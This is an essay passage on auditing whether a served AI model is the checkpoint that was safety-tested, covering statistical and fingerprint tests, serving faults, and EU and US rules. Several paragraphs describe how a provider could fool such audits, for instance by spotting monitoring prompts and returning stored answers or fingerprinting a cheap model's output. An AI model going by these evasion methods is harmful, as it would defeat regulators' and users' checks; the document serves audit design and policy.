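An auditor who can run the genuine model can use more sensitive tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one that needs only a single answer from the endpoint for each prompt. The auditor generates many answers to the same prompt with their own copy of the model, then scores all the answers, including the endpoint's, by how highly the copy ranks each token as a likely next word. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere when the answers are ranked by score. Against 99 reference answers, it should rank in the top ten about 10 percent of the time.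 If the endpoint's answers cluster at either end of the ranking over many prompts, that is a sign of a different model.

The test detected a range of substitutions better than existing methods did. Because it doesn't have to repeat prompts, its requests are also harder to pick out from normal traffic. But nobody had tried it against a provider that knew the method. Such a provider could send the genuine model the prompts most likely to give unusual ranks. The auditor needs the model's weights, so for closed models only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can use the test.

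Log probabilities are more informative than text, because they show how likely the model was to produce each token, while the text shows only the result of one random draw. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that asks an endpoint for a single token, records the log probabilities and repeats the request over time. The values vary slightly between requests even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods, so an outsider could afford to check many endpoints every day.

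This is the best available way to notice that a model's weights have changed while its name has stayed the same, but it requires the service to return log probabilities, and many don't. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that OpenAI's interface returned them for the 20 likeliest tokens and that Anthropic's returned none. OpenAI now says that its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, supports neither log probabilities nor a custom temperature. A provider that does supply log probabilities could still recognise a monitoring request, particularly if it is always the same short prompt, and return stored values. The method is also so sensitive that new hardware or serving software might look like new weights.

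Tracking detects changes from the model the endpoint served on the first day. If that model was already the wrong checkpoint, the readings will stay steady and won't reveal the error.

Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test available to users was reliable against a determined provider. They recommended attested hardware, though the provider has to install it. In their trial on one GPU with an 8-billion-weight model, secure mode reduced throughput by less than 3 percent when 64 requests ran at once.

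### Rerunning served answers

An auditor who holds the weights can check individual answers instead of averages by rerunning the model, as with archived transcripts. In Karvonen and colleagues' set-up, the provider first commits to a full specification: the weights, number format, sampling settings and random seed. Their method needed about 300 tokens to detect a 4-bit copy, and many single replies are longer than that.

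If auditors supply their own seeds in live traffic, the provider can tell which requests are audits. The service could instead derive every seed from the request number and a secret key, publish the key's digest in advance and give the key to the auditors later. It would also have to record which model answered each request, so that auditors don't compare an Opus 4.8 reply with Fable's weights.

In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider's software saves a compact fingerprint of some of the largest values inside the network as the model writes. The auditor later runs the same text through the weights the provider claims to use and checks that the values match, within a tolerance for differences between GPUs. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a service that produced a trillion tokens a day would generate about 8 terabytes of fingerprints. That is manageable, especially if the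 service kept them for only a few weeks.

In the reported experiments, *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms. These results do not show that its error rate is zero. If 1,000 honest replies produce no false alarm, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, which would mean about 3,000 false alarms a day for a service that sends a million replies a day. An auditor should treat one mismatch as a reason to look closer and a cluster of them as evidence of a change.

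The seed check also detects a form of cheating that the fingerprint misses. A provider could have a cheap model write the answer, then run the genuine model over the finished text once to create a valid fingerprint. This is faster than having the genuine model write the answer. The cheap model would have chosen the tokens, so many of them would not match the seed.

The auditor needs answers from the service to check, and for some models the provider already stores them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that it would keep all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability for 30 days, for safety purposes only. An auditor working under the company's privacy rules could draw a sample from that traffic. This sample would be better evidence than answers to the auditor's own requests, because the provider could not have known which answers an auditor would check.

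### When the service changes and the weights do not

Even an honest developer that leaves the weights unchanged can serve a model that behaves differently from the one it tested. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three overlapping faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers since early August.

The first was a routing error. From August 5, about 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour on August 31. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic doesn't specify whether those servers held exactly the same weights as the usual ones.

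The other two faults were in the software that turns the model's output into words. One was a wrong setting on one type of chip, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The other came from a flaw in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. Because of it, a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only with certain models and certain numbers of simultaneous requests. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic had exposed the flaw on August 26 by removing an older workaround it thought it no longer needed.

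Anthropic's own tests missed these problems for weeks, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. The company responded by developing more sensitive tests and promising to run quality checks continuously on the systems customers use.

The problem would also have been hard to detect with an outside test based on averages. At the initial rate of 0.8 percent, a sample of 250 answers contains about two affected ones. At the peak of 16 percent, it contains about 40. That is still below the share at which Model Equality Testing failed to detect a compressed copy. Checking answers one by one is far more efficient. If rerunning the answers identifies every affected one, a random sample of 373 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one at the initial rate, and 18 are enough at the peak. The answers should come from many users, because Anthropic's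 routing tended to keep sending the same person to the same server.

OpenAI had a comparable fault in September 2026. A bug in how its service encoded images made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding them, and OpenAI fixed it three days after releasing the models. It kept the model names the same and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who tested image understanding before the fix had underestimated it.

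Faults like these usually make a model look weaker. If a fault affects only the public service, the developer's test will overstate the danger of that service. If it affects the servers used for a dangerous-capability evaluation, the reported score will be too low, and fixing the fault later will make the model more capable without any training. Anthropic warns customers that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling software can change while the model ID stays the same, and that such an update is the most likely cause of unexpected behaviour. An auditor who finds a difference should therefore check the serving software before accusing anyone of changing the weights.

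### Who would hold the reference outputs

All these tests compare the endpoint's answers with a set of reference answers. Anyone can produce the reference answers for an open model by downloading its weights. If the model is closed, an outsider can record the endpoint's answers on release day and check whether later answers match. This shows whether the service has changed since release, but not whether it ever ran the version described in the system card. Checking that requires answers collected from the tested version itself.

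Only the developer, or an evaluator with access at the time of the test, can collect reference answers from the tested checkpoint. The developer should not be the only one to keep them, since it would then supply both sides of the comparison with the public service. An outside auditor or a government institute could choose the prompts, watch the checkpoint answer them, and store the answers with the checkpoint's digest and the exact settings. The prompts have to stay secret until the auditor uses them, or the provider could prepare for them.

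If the developer trains the model further after the capability test, the auditor needs answers from both the tested checkpoint and the released one. In the example of checkpoints A and B, 220 steps of reinforcement learning separate the two. Gao and colleagues' test often detected 42 steps of light fine-tuning, so it would probably report that the endpoint differs from A even if the service runs B. The auditor can use B's answers to check whether the service runs the release weights, and the lineage record and a retest to connect B to A.

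Each audit reveals its prompts to the provider, so the auditor needs enough new prompts to last the life of the model. Weekly audits for two years, with 25 new prompts per audit and ten answers per prompt, require 26,000 answers. At 50 tokens per answer and $50 per million tokens, the price of both Fable 5 and Astra, that costs $65. If the model also reasons for 2,000 tokens before each answer, the cost rises to about $2,700. Products with different system prompts or safeguards need their own sets.

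The alternative is to keep the weights and produce new reference answers when needed. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models. That would make this possible for a released model, but not necessarily for an earlier checkpoint that only testers used.

Outside evaluators could start comparing tested and released models without any new agreement if their contracts let them keep what they generate. METR, for example, tested an unidentified version of Mythos 5.1. If it had sent that version 25 harmless prompts, ten times each, it could have sent the same prompts with the same settings to the public endpoint after release and tested whether the two sets of answers differed. A clear difference would have given METR good reason to ask Anthropic which checkpoint METR had tested.

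## What laws and company policies require

METR could ask Anthropic which checkpoint it had tested, but a developer has to disclose this only if the law or its own promises require it. The main European code and California's statute both regulate "models", and a model can have many versions.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Signing a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to comply, and the European Commission reports that most of these providers have signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's section on dangerous capabilities, which independent experts drafted for the Commission.

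A company that has signed the Code must complete a full risk assessment, including model evaluations, before it puts a model on the European market. But the Code defines "model" as "the relevant model version(s), as the context requires". These normally include the most advanced versions, widely used ones, and versions with few or no safeguards. The company also doesn't have to repeat earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". Testing a near-final checkpoint can therefore be enough if the company has good reason to think the results still apply to the released version.

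The Code requires the company to leave a safety margin when it decides that a risk is acceptable, partly to allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment". The margin *δ* in the first section serves this purpose. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, but it requires the company to write down the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold. A company could do this by stating the largest gain on each test that it would accept in a later version.

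These arguments go into a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. The public gets at most a summary. In the report, the company must describe the versions on the market and explain how test scores compare "across the model versions". A company could comply by comparing "the launch version" with "an earlier version" without identifying either checkpoint. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

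A company must update the report and repeat the assessment when the model's capabilities change materially. The Code's examples of causes include "further post-training", new tools and more computing power for each answer. The rule therefore also covers changes that keep the same weights, such as new tools and settings like OpenAI's Pro. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update and assessment before users get the new version. This is the clearest retesting rule in any of the laws discussed here. Its weakness is that the company makes the first judgement about whether a change is material, and it may need to test the new version to find out.

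The Code lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the older one on all the quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. OpenAI makes much the same kind of argument for GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's argument for Opus 4.8 would be harder to fit to this rule, because that model beat Mythos Preview on DNA screening and on one measure of RNA prediction.

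After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to its helpful-only counterpart, if one exists. Models that are similarly safe are exempt. This provision clearly concerns the released version, but any problem the evaluators find will already have reached users.

The company has to keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, but it doesn't have to keep the weights or the full transcripts. This is odd because the Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, and nobody can rerun a test on deleted weights. The security rules call for an internal registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. Adding a digest to each entry would take little work and would show which checkpoints still exist.

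### State laws in the US

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, relies more on companies' own rules. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer that has a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card.

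| Question | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer test the release weights themselves? | No, but it must assess the "relevant" versions before release | No, but it must follow its own framework |
| Must it name the tested version? | Not by checkpoint, though it must compare scores across versions | No |
| What triggers a new assessment or report? | A material change in capabilities, tendencies, or access to tools and computing | A "substantially modified" model, as the developer's framework defines it |
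| What must it keep? | Descriptions and results of evaluations, for ten years | The unredacted form of anything it redacts from a published document, for five years |
| For whom? | The AI Office, on request | The act names no recipient |

A developer that sets a high bar for "substantially modified" could update a model many times without publishing a new report. Sending an early checkpoint to outside testers doesn't count as deployment, so it doesn't require a report either. That exemption is sensible because developers might otherwise avoid early testing.

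SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knowingly described an earlier checkpoint as the released model could break this rule, but a statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This criticism is strong when applied to tested versions, because a reporter can notice that a system card is missing, but only someone inside the company is likely to know that a score in a published card belongs to a different checkpoint. *Trust but Verify* (2026),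 a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments bring the act closer to California's law. They also define large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's main addition is to give its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules as well as enforce them, so the department may be able to require developers to name tested versions without a new law.

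Illinois went further in July 2026 by becoming the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the act. Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit covers compliance, so its value for establishing that the released model is the one that was tested depends on what the developer has promised. An auditor can check whether a company kept a promise to test its final checkpoint, but can check little if the company promised only "appropriate" testing.

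A draft House bill from June would override these state laws for three years, which could stop the Illinois audits before they start (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The same draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Senate negotiators want the government to be able to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That power would make version control more important, because a developer could train a model further after the government had cleared it.

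### Company frameworks

The three largest Western developers have all moved from using numerical triggers to decide when to retest a model towards relying on judgement. The earlier triggers were based on "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method.

| Developer and policy | Earlier trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Effective compute more than doubles (2023) | An incremental update brings an "unexpectedly significant" gain in capability (April 2025) |
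| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Effective compute grows sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | A later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better (September 2025) |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Effective compute grows fourfold, or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements (2024) | A deployed model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last risk report (February 2026) |

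The old numerical thresholds were not a good safeguard against late changes, since none would have triggered new testing after a stage as short as the smaller Apertus model's last two hours of training. But an auditor with the training records could have checked whether a company had followed them. It is much harder to prove that a company should have regarded a model as "significantly more capable". OpenAI's wording is also somewhat circular, because a company usually has to test an update to learn that its gain in capability was unexpected.

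Anthropic's trigger requires the company to publish an analysis of how the new model changes the last risk report, but not to run a full set of new tests. In practice, the company tests more than that wording requires.

OpenAI's 2025 framework gives the most direct guidance on which version to test. Under the framework, evaluations should estimate what a determined attacker could get from the model OpenAI is considering for deployment. Testers should use the strongest settings and, if necessary, a separate "helpful-only" variant that hardly ever refuses. This links the test to the release without requiring the tested and released models to have identical weights.

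Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company takes on more legal risk by promising to test the exact release weights than by promising to use its judgement. Regulators who want precise commitments will probably have to write them into the rules.

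None of these triggers determines what a company has to keep, and Anthropic's separate promise to preserve weights covers only its publicly released models.

### Reporting standards and scores

In August 2025, researchers proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. The details that a developer should report include the model version tested, how the tests worked, and how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.

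On this point, OpenAI's card for o3-mini does well. xAI's card for Grok 4 Fast, which has only a single "near-final" label, does badly. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 does well on its automated CB-2 tests but badly on its CB-1 tests. A single grade for the whole card would obscure that difference, which matters because readers most need to trace the CB-1 scores.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. The highest grade in the December 2025 edition was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each grade combines more than 30 indicators, ranging from safety research to governance, so here too a company could earn a good grade without saying which checkpoint it had tested.

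Proposed audits are meant to provide stronger evidence than a published statement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. At the lowest level, an auditor would have to accept much of what the developer says about its checkpoints. The highest level would require something like the attested tests and reruns described earlier, which developers have not yet shown to be practical for the largest models on long agent tasks.

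### Should only the release weights count?

A strict rule would make accountability clear by accepting a dangerous-capability result only if it came from the released weights. An auditor could compare two digests instead of deciding whether an earlier version was "representative" or a change was "material". If the model later helped someone cause serious harm, the company couldn't defend itself with results from a different version. The former OpenAI employee who objected to testing checkpoints that the company then developed further made a similar point.

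A strict rule would delay each update by four weeks, including those that fix safety problems, because the Code suggests a minimum of 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, for most evaluations. OpenAI replaced the first model behind its chat-latest name after 27 days, so a four-week test of that model would have ended a day after customers stopped using it. Later updates came after 43 and 62 days. Developers could respond by releasing fewer, larger updates, which might be easier to test properly but would leave known faults unfixed for longer.

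A strict rule could also weaken early testing. Apollo Research's warning about an early version of Claude Opus 4 was useful because Anthropic still had time to correct the model. If regulators gave developers no credit for such tests, developers would have less reason to pay for them. The Code handles this better by requiring lighter tests throughout development and the full assessment before release.

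The decisive objection to a rule that counts only tests of the released version is that it would exclude tests of helpful-only versions, which are trained not to refuse requests. GPT-5 Thinking refused every prompt in SecureBio's agent and long-form tasks, so testing only the released version would have shown no dangerous ability, though an attacker who got past the refusals might have found plenty. The rule would also need an exception for compression, because the 8-bit copy that customers use doesn't have the same weights as the 16-bit original.

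People disagree more broadly about how detailed the law should be. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the US think tank AEI, argues that required transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a reasonable argument against fixing a test method in law, but not against requiring developers to name the model version behind each test result, since that is itself a form of transparency.

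The better rule is to count results from early and helpful-only versions of a model if the developer names the checkpoint tested for each result and runs a short retest on the release weights. Naming a checkpoint takes almost no work and causes no delay. The retest adds some work, but much less than repeating trials with people.

### Who can inspect the weights

The European Commission now has the clearest legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* reproduces the part of the AI Act that grants this power, in force since August 2, 2026. The AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents a company has supplied are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate serious risks.

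The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets inspectors demand, among other things, "access to model weights", the source code and the infrastructure hosting the model. They can be given every kind of access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also order a company to switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors do. That would make it harder for the provider to recognise an audit and prepare a special answer, which is a risk in most tests run from outside the company.

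With this access, inspectors could compute the digest of the weights in service and compare it with the record of the tested version. If the two don't match and the company can't justify the difference, the AI Act allows the Commission to require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company broke the law. Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

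Inspectors can't examine a checkpoint that the company has deleted, and the Code doesn't require companies to keep checkpoints. The regulation refers throughout to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so a company might argue that an unreleased helpful-only version falls outside a request. The Code's broad definition of a model would help the Commission counter that argument, at least for companies that have signed the Code.

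Finding people to do the work may be harder. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. Many of the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models gained it by working with those companies.

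The state laws give no US body a comparable power. SB 53 gives California's Attorney General no right to inspect weights, although a lawsuit could force a company to hand over evidence. An Illinois auditor will work under a contract with the developer, which could include access to the weights. Government testers in the US and Britain examined GPT-5.5 before its release, but they relied on OpenAI to tell them how the checkpoint they tested differed from the released model.
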